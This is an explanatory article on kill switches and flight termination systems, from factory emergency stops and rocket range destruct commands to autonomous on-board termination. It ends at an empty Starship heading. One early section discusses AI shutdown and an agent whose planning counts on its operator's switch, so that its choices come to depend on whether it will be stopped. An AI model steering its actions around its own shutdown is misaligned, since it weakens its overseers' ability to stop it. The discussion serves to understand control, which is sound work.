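# Remote destruct commands and off-switches for autonomous systems, and their limits

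## What a remote stop is and why it reassures

A remote stop is a command from outside that halts or destroys a system acting on its own. Safety officers can blow up a rocket that strays from its path, drone operators can end a flight, and a company that runs an AI model can cut the power to its servers. Machine builders usually call it an emergency stop, while politicians and journalists usually call it a kill switch. The equipment differs greatly between fields, but people want much the same thing from it, a way to end the trouble when a system has gone wrong and nobody can yet explain why. The stop works only if each of several steps succeeds.

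### From fault to standstill

The familiar example is the red button on a factory machine. Suppose a conveyor belt catches a worker's sleeve. Someone has to (1) notice it, (2) decide to stop the belt, and (3) send the command by hitting the button. The belt's control circuit has to (4) receive the command. The command then has to (5) take effect and last, which means the motor stops and stays off while somebody frees the sleeve. Every remote stop goes through these five steps, though in some systems a computer carries out the early ones.

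Much of the engineering in a factory stop goes into shortening these steps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger one. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing and stay in effect until a person resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine. The standard also requires designers to build the stop so that nobody needs to consider its effects before deciding to use it. A worker who sees a sleeve caught in a belt should not have to wonder whether a sudden halt will wreck the gearbox or drop a load on a colleague, because the designer has already considered those risks.

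A factory button is barely remote, because the worker stands next to the belt, sees the fault and hears the motor stop. At a distance, these steps depend on separate communication links. FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the US aviation regulator on drones that lose contact with their pilots, distinguishes the uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, from the downlink, which carries information about its condition back. The pilot needs the downlink to notice a fault and the uplink to stop the aircraft, and a single failure can cut both.

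A remote stop command also may not reach every place where the system is running in time. In a factory, the designer decides in advance which section of machinery each button stops, which ISO calls its "span of control". The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 adds that where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all the related equipment whose continued running might be dangerous. Nobody can set such a boundary in advance for software that people can copy from one computer to another. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), an article for *Scientific American*, quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, as saying that at one site you "literally unplug a cable", but that a worldwide shutdown is "an almost impossible thing to do".

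### Commands, keep-alive signals and timers

The factory button stops the machine by sending it a message, so if the message is lost, the machine keeps running. A system with a keep-alive signal runs only while it receives the signal, so a lost message causes an unwanted stop instead of a missed one. A timer needs no signal. An oven set to switch off after an hour will do so even if nobody is home or the roast isn't done. A timer therefore limits how long a fault can last, but it cannot respond to the fault.

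Working systems often combine these mechanisms. European Union rules require remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically when it receives a stop signal (a command) and also when it detects no "validation signal" (a keep-alive signal) within a set time. A US Air Force procedure for the RQ-7B Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, combines a missing signal with a timer. After 15 seconds without a link, the aircraft flies to a holding point and circles. If the link has not come back within an hour, the flight termination system (the equipment, separate from guidance, that ends a vehicle's flight on command or by rule) ends the flight. The procedure presumably allows an hour because many lost links come back, and a drone that came down at the first gap in the radio signal would itself be a hazard.

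A keep-alive signal is attractive because nobody has to get a message through to a system that is already failing. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested one to Hall for the chips in AI data centres. But the link has to work all the time, not just when something goes wrong, and the equipment cannot distinguish a deliberate silence from a dead transmitter. Operators who tire of false stops will want a longer timeout, but a faulty system keeps running until the timeout ends. Without some automatic check, a keep-alive signal also doesn't help with the first two steps, because someone still has to notice the fault and decide to stop the signal.

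### Halting and destroying

After a halt, people can still inspect the machine, repair it and restart it, though they may restart it too soon. The machine may also still hold a good deal of energy. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from the robot maker's manual, lists three ways for a robot to stop: lose power at once, come to a controlled stop and then lose power, or stop with the drives still powered. Cutting power at once is not always safest, since an arm that loses power may drop what it is carrying. ISO notes that magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place, and braking devices may have to keep operating during an emergency stop.

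A rocket cannot halt in mid-air, so the range safety officer's destruct command breaks it up. This leaves debris and no chance of a restart, so a mistaken decision cannot be reversed, and some of the evidence about the fault is lost too. On some other machines, any kind of stop is of little use. Both ISO and the European Union exempt machinery from needing an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk.

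Halting an AI model does not destroy it. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Cutting the power to a server stops inference on that server completely, but the weights stay on the disk, ready for the next start, and any copies elsewhere are untouched. To destroy the model, someone would have to delete every copy. People who disagree about whether a model "can be switched off" may therefore be talking about different things, some about halting it and others about destroying it.

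### Why it reassures, and on what conditions

A remote stop is probably reassuring mainly because the person using it needs to understand so little about the fault. An officer who watches a rocket veer off course can destroy it without knowing which valve stuck. This works if people can tell that something is wrong, and if stopping is safer than continuing whatever the cause. Both conditions hold for a conveyor belt, but less obviously for AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, lists questions that may need an answer before anyone issues a shutdown order. These include where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that measure and how to contact them, and how anyone will verify the result. Answering them takes much of the understanding that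 a remote stop is supposed to make unnecessary, although the list is meant for policymakers, and a company that sees its own servers misbehave could skip a good part of it.

People also trust a stop because it does not depend on the part that failed. The European Union requires self-propelled machinery to have, where safety requires it, an emergency device with a fully independent control in case the main means of stopping fails. But the two systems must actually be separate. A button that only sends a request to the frozen computer will do nothing, and two circuits that share a power supply can fail together.

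A stop also reassures people because it looks final. On a factory machine it mostly is, because no start command is allowed to work on the stopped operations until someone resets the button. In other systems, a stop is final only if it reaches everything it is meant to stop. If a command reaches nine of the ten servers running a harmful program, it ends most of the computing but may not reduce the harm at all.

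A stop also puts a person in charge. The European Union's rules for autonomous mobile machinery provide for a supervisor, who must receive a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and whose remote control is limited to stopping it, starting it or moving it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. To protect anyone, a supervisor needs information, the power to act and the will to use it, and even rules this careful cannot supply the will. A supervisor who cannot see a fault, or does not dare to act on it, only gives the public someone to blame afterwards. Nitzberg told Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the facts. Vermeer thinks that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, companies have incentives not to use it, because a shutdown loses them money and ground to competitors. Feldgoise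 and colleagues add that the party with technical control of a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology.

ISO and European Union rules both treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, never as a substitute for them. One such safeguard is a guard over a machine's belt, which prevents a worker's sleeve from getting caught.

### Turing and Wiener

The idea of using a power switch to control thinking machines is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing raised it in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951. No recording survives, but the BBC's transcript and Turing's own script do, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Most of the talk argues that a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Near the end, Turing turns to people who simply dislike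 the idea, and allows that a machine might come to think more intelligently than we do. He says people might still keep such machines under control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but the human race would find the experience deeply humbling.

Turing's subject here is human pride, and he grants the switch for the sake of argument without discussing whether it would work. He thinks the danger, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come "within the next" thousand years, so he is not warning of anything urgent. Still, cutting the power at "strategic moments" requires someone to know which moments those are, and earlier in the same talk Turing gives a reason to doubt that anyone can. He says the person who gives a machine its orders need not know what will come of them, any more than someone planting a seed needs to understand germination.

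Nine years later Norbert Wiener made this the centre of his argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), published in *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In the article he attacks the belief that people can change a machine's course at any time because people made it. He argues that machines act faster than we do, so we may intervene too late, like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall. We may also understand what a machine did only long after it has done it.

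Wiener then argues more generally that being able to change a machine's course is not enough to prevent a disaster, because we may lack the information we need to know when to do so. He compares this with ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no signal of their position, so the patient cannot stand up. Similarly, when a machine handles data faster than we can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The boy might have drowned if he had needed to search his master's books for the charm that stops the broom.

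Of the five steps, the apprentice fails at sending, because he does not have the command. In Wiener's other example, the owner of a bottle factory fails at noticing. The factory runs for maximum output, and he goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His switch works, and he could have used it on any day of those six months. Wiener's conclusion requires only that the harm happen before the operator learns of it, which is possible even when the process is slow and the machines are quite stupid.

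His factual evidence was slight. It was mainly checkers programs that learned to beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and the rest was analogy and folk tale. But his argument depends little on the state of computing in 1960. His remedy, which has lasted, is that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

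### Machines that take the switch into account

Wiener's broom would carry water in the same way whether or not a charm existed to stop it. Most machines are like this. A conveyor belt, for example, would run the same way if nobody could press its stop button.

An agent here is a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve its goals. Theorists describe those goals with a utility, a number that represents how much the agent prefers an outcome. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to a delivered parcel and 0 to an undelivered one. If it leaves the operator's switch out of its forecast and expects no other trouble, it values the trip at 10. If it expects a 30 per cent chance that the operator will stop it on the way, it values the trip at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Anything that changes the chance of a stop then changes the plan's score, just as a blocked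 road would, even if the robot has no fear of being off and no feelings of any kind.

Such planning may be harmless, as when a robot that expects the operator to switch it off at six delivers the urgent parcels first. But it weakens one of the reasons for trusting a stop, which is that engineers keep the stop's controls independent of the rest of the machine. That is enough for a conveyor belt or a rocket, but an agent's choices can still depend on what it expects the switch to do, even when the wiring is wholly separate. Wiener came close to this point in a passage on slavery, where he wrote that the slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

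## The destruct command on rocket ranges

Command destruct is the destruction of a vehicle in flight by radio command from the ground. The range safety officer decides whether to send the command. US ranges have worked this way since the late 1940s, and in that time officers have missed a runaway rocket and destroyed a healthy one. Unlike the delivery robot that takes its own shutdown into account, a rocket behaves the same whether or not someone on the ground can destroy it. If the command fails to stop the rocket, the fault therefore lies with the equipment or the people.

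### Juárez, 1947

After World War II, the US Army fired captured German V-2 rockets at White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. On 15 May 1947 one developed steering trouble and came down near the town of Alamogordo, and on 29 May another hit the ground outside Ciudad Juárez in Mexico, according to White Sands Missile Range Museum's *A Brief History of White Sands Proving Ground, 1941-1965* (2020). The rocket that hit Mexico was the first Hermes II, a V-2 modified to carry a ramjet-powered upper stage, according to the museum's *The V-2 Program* (2020). Time's *Safety Man*, a magazine report written while V-2s were still flying, puts the impact four miles from the centre of the city of almost 49,000 people, who were celebrating their spring fiesta and took the bang for part of the show. NASA records no injuries.

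The range apparently had the means to stop this rocket. Lieutenant Colonel Harold Turner, who commanded White Sands, blamed a failed gyroscope for the wrong course, but he also said that his safety staff had made an "error in judgment" by not shutting off the motors as soon as they knew the rocket had swerved. The *El Paso Times* reported this the next day, and Alamogordo Town News' *Alamogordo, White Sands and The Missiles that Blew Up* reprints the story. Swopes, who runs an aviation history site, later wrote that someone prevented the safety officer from acting. Turner did not mention this, and it may be a legend.

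White Sands then told Herbert Karsch, its flight safety officer, to work out a system. Two observers followed each rocket by telescope, one watching for drift east or west and the other for drift north or south. Each telescope had a screen in front of it marked with curved lines, and a rocket that crossed a line would probably leave the range, which measured 90 by 35 miles. Karsch could then send one radio signal to cut off the fuel or, in bad cases, another to blow off the nose so that the rocket fell nearby. Later, an analogue computer also used the observers' readings to calculate where the rocket would land. Modern ranges follow much the same plan with better instruments.

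### Predicting where the rocket will land

An officer who watched only a rocket's position would act too late, because a rocket keeps going after its engine stops. Ranges therefore track the instantaneous impact point, which is the place where the vehicle would come down if its thrust ended now. For a rocket at height h, climbing at speed v and moving horizontally at speed u, the distance from the point below the rocket to the impact point is roughly

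d = u × (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The formula ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. Take a rocket 30 km up, climbing at 1,000 m/s and moving horizontally at 500 m/s. If its engine stopped, it would stay in the air for another 230 seconds and land 115 km away. A fault that pushed it sideways at only 1 m/s² would move the impact point by about 230 metres for every second that it lasted.

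Small errors in the measured speed become large errors in the predicted impact point. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), a review of the US Air Force's main launch ranges in Florida and California, explains that radar operators need several seconds of readings to get a steady value for the speed. After a sudden turn, the true impact point may be hundreds of feet from the one displayed. The rocket's own guidance system sends down better data with less delay, which lets an officer spot a failure during stage separation three or four seconds sooner.

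A faulty guidance system can steer a rocket off course while its data indicate a normal flight. The National Research Council describes a Minuteman III missile test in March 1990 in which the guidance data looked safe while the impact point was moving rapidly away from the planned path. An older set of US rules for commercial launches, *§ 417.301* and the sections after it in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires at least two independent sources of position data, one of which must not depend on the guidance system.

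### The lines and the officer

Before launch, analysts work out which places the vehicle must not hit and draw limits on the map, commonly called destruct lines. They must leave a margin between each line and the people it protects to allow for tracking errors, delays in the data and in the command, and the distance a turning rocket can cover during those delays. During the flight, the officer watches the impact point move across a display of the planned path and the lines. If the impact point crosses a line where the flight plan has no gate, the rules call for the officer to end the flight.

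The officer does not have to estimate in a few seconds how many people live under the flight path or how far the debris will spread, because the analysts have already made those estimates.

The National Research Council reports that at both of the Air Force's ranges, a complete loss of tracking data is also in itself a reason to end a flight, even if nothing suggests that the rocket has left its course. Analysts calculate beforehand how long the rocket may fly without data, based on how soon it could endanger anyone. The tracking data in effect serve as a keep-alive signal, except that an officer, rather than an automatic system, acts when the data stop.

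Launch companies have the same reason to hesitate that Vermeer sees in AI companies, because a stop costs them money. To deal with this, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which the US test ranges share, puts range safety staff in charge of the control consoles. The organisation flying the rocket needs their approval before doing anything that would activate the system.

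### From the transmitter to the charge

The officer's switch controls a ground transmitter. US rules require a second transmitter that takes over automatically if the first shows signs of failing. They also require antennas that can reach the rocket whichever way it is pointing, because a rocket that needs destroying may well be tumbling.

The Space Shuttle's boosters are an example of the equipment that receives the command. Each Shuttle had two, one on either side of its large fuel tank, and they burned solid fuel, which nobody can shut off once it is lit. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, a guide for engineers, lists two antennas feeding two receivers on each booster, and two batteries, one for range safety and one for recovery. The ranges' current standard is stricter about power. It requires a dedicated power source for each of the two duplicate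 paths, along with separate cables and connectors.

The command went from the receivers through a distributor to two detonators. Between the detonators and the main charge was a safe-and-arm device. In its safe position, it interrupted the explosive path, so a detonator that went off by accident would set off nothing else. Ground staff armed it about five minutes before the boosters lit. After that, a firing detonator would set off a small transfer charge inside the device, then a detonating fuse, then a long shaped charge that would cut the booster's steel case open along 70 per cent of its length. A solid rocket produces thrust only while its case holds hot gas under pressure, so opening the case ends the thrust, although the fuel keeps burning.

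The ranges' standard requires a destruct command to end the rocket's thrust, or at least leave the rocket tumbling so that it cannot travel much further. The charge must break solid fuel into pieces small enough not to cause a serious explosion on the ground. It must also disperse liquid fuel, usually by rupturing the tank. "Destruct" is a slightly misleading word because the charge must not make the fuel detonate. On some vehicles the range will accept an engine shutdown alone, if the risk from the rocket landing in one piece is low enough. The termination must always be irrevocable, much as a factory stop must last.

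Some parts of the Shuttle booster's destruct system came in pairs, but it had only one distributor, one safe-and-arm device and one shaped charge. The current standard also lets a range approve a single charge, provided two separate initiators can set it off, one at each end.

### Separation from guidance

The ranges' standard requires a flight termination system to work independently of the rest of the vehicle, and no failure elsewhere may prevent it from working. The main reason is that the guidance system is a likely cause of the emergency. According to the National Research Council, a Titan IV failed in Florida in August 1998 after a momentary loss of power reset its guidance system in flight. The system apparently behaved as if the rocket were still on the launch pad and began the opening turn again. Aerodynamic forces then tore the vehicle apart. A termination system that relied on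 the guidance system to recognise an emergency would have been useless, because the guidance system was treating the flight as normal.

By 1954, designers at White Sands had found a crude way to bypass a missile's guidance system. According to the museum's history of the V-2 programme, the ground command on the Hermes A3B triggered a guillotine inside the missile. The blade cut a control line, which ended the thrust, and the power leads to all four steering fins, so the missile could not hold its attitude even if the guidance system kept issuing corrections.

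Full separation adds weight and expense, and the standard allows some exceptions. The two systems may share a connection where the termination system needs one, for instance to shut down an engine or report its condition. They may share a component only if the rocket's owner demonstrates that this does not make the termination system less reliable.

### What it takes to show 0.999

The Range Commanders Council requires a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means that the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 uses, and that a system exactly at that limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing evidence as strong as that required. The same figure appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

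Suppose engineers tried to prove this by testing alone. If the true reliability is 0.999, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is 0.999ⁿ. To reach 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need a run of successes so long that this chance is no more than 0.05:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

They would need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial failed, they would need about 4,740 in total. Each full trial would use up a set of explosives and probably much of a rocket.

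Real flights provide far too few trials. The National Research Council counted 22 destruct commands, 11 from each coast, during 604 launches between 1988 and November 1999. At that rate it would take more than 1,600 years to reach 2,995 commands. Even if all 22 worked, they would support a reliability of only about 0.87 at the same confidence. NASA's guide reports that the Shuttle's system had flown more than 70 times without a failure. But on nearly all of those flights the system only had to avoid firing, so the record is decent evidence that it would not fire by mistake and very little evidence that it would work when an officer needed it.

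Engineers therefore support the 0.999 reliability figure by other means. US regulations require an analysis that combines the actual or predicted reliability of every part in a statistical model. Under the ranges' standard, designers count as meeting the requirement if they follow its design rules, test the components thoroughly and check the whole system before flight. This approach is reasonable, and there is no obvious alternative, but 0.999 is still a prediction about a design rather than an observed success rate.

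The 0.999 figure also covers only one part of the system. US rules set the same figure for the ground command system, and the Air Force's rules in 2000 set it for the ground part of the tracking system over a one-hour period. If the three parts fail independently and each just meets its target, all three will work 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.997 of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is about 3 in 1,000. None of these figures includes the officer's reliability, although people were the weak part of the system at Juárez.

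### When two receivers fail together

Duplicate equipment is how a system can be more reliable than its parts. Suppose a receiver fails to pass on a command 1 time in 100. With two receivers, either of which can fire the charge, a command is lost only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

which is ten times better than the requirement, from parts that are ten times worse than it.

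Now suppose that a tenth of each receiver's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fire in the compartment they share or a bad batch of components. The chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each receiver also fails for reasons of its own with a chance of 0.009. The chance of losing both is then about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or about 1 in 900

The pair is now almost eleven times as likely to fail as first calculated, and it just misses the requirement. A third receiver would hardly help. If the receivers failed independently, it would cut the chance of failure to 1 in a million, but with the shared cause the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000, because whatever disables two receivers at once will presumably disable the third as well. The engineers would do better to spend their money on addressing the shared cause.

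Many of the rules in the ranges' standard make sense as attempts to do this. Designers must mount the duplicate parts as far apart as they can, on opposite sides of the vehicle if possible, and in different orientations where feasible, so that one shock or fire is less likely to damage both. The equipment must also survive while the vehicle is flying erratically or breaking up. Separating the parts does not protect against a design error that both receivers share, though thorough testing may find one. The tenth in this example is only an assumption, and the real share is hard to measure because the system so rarely fails.

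### Stops that came in time, and one that did not

In *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017) counted launch vehicle errors on 52 of 795 US orbital launches between 1980 and 2015, or about 1 in 15. Many of these flights did not need to be stopped from the ground, because a satellite in the wrong orbit does not endanger people below.

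On 3 May 1986 a Delta rocket carrying GOES-G, a weather satellite, left Cape Canaveral. Its first-stage engine shut down after 71 seconds, according to *GOES G going for a short ride aboard Delta Launch Vehicle 178*, a photo caption from NOAA, the US agency that would have used the satellite. The range safety officer destroyed the rocket at 91 seconds, according to the caption to the next photo, *GOES G ends in a fiery explosion*. The five steps, from noticing the fault to breaking up the vehicle, took 20 seconds.

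The Challenger accident, on 28 January of the same year, was a harder test, and it strongly supports keeping the destruct system separate from the guidance system. When the Shuttle broke up, its two boosters came out of the fireball still burning and flew without control for another 37 seconds, until the range safety system destroyed them about 110 seconds after launch, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The Shuttle's guidance computers were in the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, which had broken apart. The destruct equipment on the boosters still worked because it had its own antennas, receivers and power.

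The destruct command did not help Challenger's crew. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that any of the escape or abort systems it considered would have saved them. Carrying explosives for safety also adds a way for a machine to be destroyed. Because the fuel tank carried charges too, investigators had to consider whether the destruct system had caused the accident. They ruled this out after searchers recovered those charges intact.

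The number of destruct commands sent can overstate how much difference they made. The National Research Council describes the commands as often superfluous, because the vehicle explodes or breaks up before the officer can react. In October 2014, an Antares rocket carrying supplies to the space station lost thrust after an explosion in its engines about 15 seconds into the flight, and fell back towards its launch site in Virginia. NASA reports that safety staff sent the destruct command just before the rocket hit the ground, to limit the damage from the impact.

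The best-known failure involved a Snark, an early American cruise missile. The usual account is that one launched from Cape Canaveral in December 1956 left its course, kept flying after the officer sent the destruct command, and disappeared in the direction of Brazil. Either the command did not arrive or it had no effect, and the two look the same from the ground. A V-2 with its engine off would have fallen within minutes, but the Snark had wings, a jet engine and fuel for thousands of miles, so one failed command let it travel to another continent. Such failures seem very uncommon, and the National Research Council, looking back over the 1990s, called the total failure of a termination system "extremely rare".

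### Missed stops and mistaken ones

Officers and their equipment have also ended flights that should have continued. Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, lists two "inadvertent" terminations: of a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, in March 1999, and of a Strategic Target System vehicle, a rocket used as a target in missile-defence tests, in November 2001. Both losses helped prompt a new generation of termination equipment. By early 2011 NASA's Dryden centre in California, where Tow managed the project, had used the new equipment in about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure. By the arithmetic above, 80 successes in a row support a reliability of about 0.96.

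According to Rocket Lab, which built the Electron, the first one was flying normally when safety officials ended its flight on 25 May 2017, about four minutes after it left New Zealand. A contractor had set up a piece of ground equipment wrongly, and the officials stopped receiving usable data on the rocket's position, so their procedures called for termination. They had no way of knowing that the rocket was healthy, so it seems unfair to call this an error of judgement.

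The National Research Council says that ranges ask for two tracking sources largely to prevent this kind of loss. One source would be enough to protect the public if the officer destroyed the rocket whenever that source failed. The second source protects the rocket, but only if, as with the two receivers, the two sources do not depend on the same equipment.

A simple calculation explains why an officer should sometimes destroy a rocket that is probably fine. Let p be the probability that the rocket is dangerous, given what the officer can see. Let H be the average harm if a dangerous rocket flies on, and L the loss if the officer destroys a good one. Destroying it is the better choice when

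p × H > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + H)

If the harm would be 99 times the loss, the officer should destroy the rocket once the chance of danger passes 1 per cent, even though 99 of every 100 rockets destroyed right at that threshold would have been harmless. Over empty ocean, the harm may be no greater than the loss, so the threshold is at least 50 per cent and it makes sense to wait for better data. Officers don't calculate this at the console, but the people who decide where the destruct lines go have to make some such comparison, whether or not they write it down.

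The equipment involves a similar choice. Suppose two receivers fail independently, and each misses 1 real command in 100 and triggers without a command on 1 flight in a million. If either receiver can set off the charge, the pair misses 1 command in 10,000 but fires by mistake on 1 flight in 500,000, twice as often as a single receiver would. If both receivers must trigger to set off the charge, the pair fires by mistake on only 1 flight in a trillion but misses about 1 command in 50. Reducing both kinds of failure requires better receivers or more of them, and more receivers add weight.

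The ranges' standard puts public safety ahead of the mission. No single failure may prevent the destruct system from working, but a single failure that might trigger it by mistake is acceptable if analysis shows that it would not endanger people and the rocket's owner formally accepts the risk to the mission.

For the ground station, the Code of Federal Regulations is much stricter about mistaken commands than about missed ones. The station must be 0.999 reliable, but the chance that it sends an unwanted command during a flight must be below 1 in 10 million. The difference makes sense because officers seldom need the system. According to the National Research Council's figures, they send a command on about 1 launch in 27, so a station that fails once in 1,000 attempts would fail when needed on about 1 launch in 27,000. An unwanted command, however, could occur on any launch. The strict limit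 applies only to the equipment, so it would not have saved the Electron, whose termination was deliberate.

When people are on board, L includes their lives. The Shuttle's designers considered a way to end the boosters' thrust without destroying the vehicle, which might have given a crew some chance of escape. According to the Presidential Commission, they dropped the idea in April 1973, partly because strengthening the orbiter to withstand the sudden loss of thrust would have added 19,600 pounds. As a result, during the first two minutes of every flight, the crew could not have expected to survive if the officer stopped the boosters. For crewed vehicles, the current standard requires ranges to build a delay into the ground equipment between shutting down the engines and firing the charge, if the crew need one to escape. The length of the delay depends on the vehicle, the escape system and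 the danger to the public while the officer waits.

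## Rockets that decide on board when to self-destruct

In autonomous flight termination, an on-board computer uses preset rules to decide when to end a flight, with no human involved during the flight. The rocket still carries destruct charges, but every step from detecting the fault to receiving the command happens on board. This removes the need for a hurried officer's decision and a long radio link. Termination still depends on the rules people wrote before launch and on the vehicle breaking up once the charges fire.

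### Why the decision left the ground

According to *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, a trade magazine article from Mobility Engineering Technology, an officer on the ground has three to five seconds to end a flight when something goes wrong. Sending the command takes up part of that, which leaves about 2.5 seconds to read the data and decide. These figures presumably describe the most dangerous moments soon after lift-off, since the Delta rocket of 1986 flew for 20 seconds between its engine failure and its destruction. The article promotes a company that sells on-board units, and it focuses on the risk that a rushed officer will destroy a good rocket, though the same officer could just as easily fail to destroy a bad one.

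The radio link is the other weakness. A ground transmitter can reach a rocket only while the rocket is above the horizon, which means within a distance of roughly

d = √(2Rh)

where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km, and h is the rocket's height. For a rocket 150 km up, d is about 1,400 km. A rocket on its way to orbit may still be burning its engines when it gets that far, so a range needs more transmitters along the flight path, each with its own staff and upkeep. A rocket that is tumbling or on fire may also lose contact in full view of an antenna.

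By 2015 much of this ground equipment was ageing, and the US Department of Defense asked NASA to develop an on-board alternative. Lisa Valencia, who managed the project, told the magazine that her team had expected the work to take a year, but it took four and involved hundreds of mandatory tests and several test flights. NASA then offered the design free to American companies. Valencia also said that ranges used to need days to prepare for a single rocket, whereas several vehicles can now fly at once, each with its own unit. That matters when boosters fly back to land while the upper stage is still climbing.

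The US military then made the change compulsory for satellite launches from its main ranges in Florida and California. *Flight Termination System*, a Vandenberg Space Force Base web page for companies launching from the Californian range, lists a memo that required them to switch by 1 October 2025. According to the trade news service Inside Defense, the Air Force had earlier expected all its certified launch providers to switch by the end of 2023, and was still working through difficulties with missile test programmes. The memo's stated reasons are resiliency, lower cost and capacity. They do not include better decisions about when to destroy a rocket, although "resiliency" may cover the risk of losing a ground station when it is needed.

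### From position to command

An on-board unit has navigation sensors separate from the guidance system. These are typically a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial sensor, which tracks the rocket's movement by adding up its accelerations. The two tend to fail in different ways, since a receiver can lose its signal suddenly, while an inertial sensor needs no signal but becomes less accurate over time.

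The unit uses these data to calculate the impact point many times a second and compares the flight with the stored rules. These rules might end the flight if the impact point crosses a destruct line, if the rocket's speed at a given moment is far from the planned value, or if the unit has had no good position data for longer than a set time. The last of these is much the same as the old rule for officers who lose all tracking data. Vandenberg calls the file of settings for one mission the "mission data load", and its page for launch companies includes a timeline and test cases for checking that file before launch.

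Units with several processors can put the decision to a vote. With three processors and a two-out-of-three vote, engineers largely avoid the trade-off between missed and mistaken commands that a pair of receivers forces on them. Suppose that each processor misses 1 real emergency in 100 and triggers by mistake on 1 flight in a million, and that they fail independently. The vote misses an emergency only if at least two processors miss it:

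3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,400

The system destroys a healthy rocket on about 3 flights in a trillion. As with the receivers on older rockets, these figures don't hold if the failures have a shared cause. Three processors that run the same program on the same mission file will all make the same mistake, so a vote among them won't catch it.

### Starship, April 2023

SpaceX's two-stage Starship rocket first flew on 20 April 2023, from Boca Chica, Texas. During the climb it left its expected path, and its on-board system issued a destruct command. The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, wrote to SpaceX on 7 September 2023 that the rocket had broken up "after an unexpected delay".

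Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds. SpaceX later reported that the command had fired all the detonators as expected and that the vehicle broke up 237 seconds after its engines lit, so the command must have come a little over three and a quarter minutes into the flight. The on-board system had carried out the first four steps and the charges had gone off, but a very large rocket full of fuel kept tumbling in one piece.

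The likely explanation is that the charges made holes in the tanks without tearing the vehicle apart, and that the air was too thin to finish the job. The pressure of the air on a moving vehicle is

q = ½ρv²

where ρ is the density of the air and v is the speed. At a height of 12 km, where ρ is about 0.31 kg/m³, a rocket moving at 500 m/s meets a pressure of about 39,000 pascals. A tumbling rocket turns its side to that pressure and usually breaks. At 35 km, ρ is only about 0.0085 kg/m³ and the pressure at the same speed is about 1,060 pascals, a thirty-seventh as much. Starship was roughly 30 to 40 km up when the charges fired. A charge that is adequate low down, where the air helps, may be too weak higher up.

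A delay like this can use up the margin that analysts leave when they draw the destruct lines. In the earlier example of a rocket 30 km up, a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² would move the impact point by about 8 km in 40 seconds if the engines kept running. Starship was over the sea, so the delay harmed no one below.

On other rockets besides Starship, a stop has worked as commanded but left too much of the vehicle intact. A study for the FAA describes a trend towards systems that only cut the thrust and carry no explosives to disperse the fuel. With such systems, some stages have survived until they hit the ground and exploded. Some upper stages have also survived when the system acted on a lower stage, because nothing on board would destroy a stage that came loose.

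SpaceX led the investigation into the April flight under FAA oversight, and its report listed 63 corrective actions. Those the FAA described included more analysis and testing of the on-board safety system, but most were unrelated to the destruct system, such as changes to the rocket to prevent leaks and fires, and a stronger launch pad. SpaceX's licence covered only one launch, so the company had to apply for a change to the licence and show that it had carried out the actions that directly affected public safety. Musk wrote in a post, reproduced by the space news site NASASpaceflight (2023), that 57 of the 63 actions applied to the second flight and six to later ones.

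On that flight, in November 2023, mission control lost contact with the vehicle minutes after launch, and SpaceX believed the self-destruct system had activated, according to OPB's *A 'successful failure'* (2023). This suggests the system still triggered when it should, but does not show how quickly the vehicle broke up.

### Starship, January 2025

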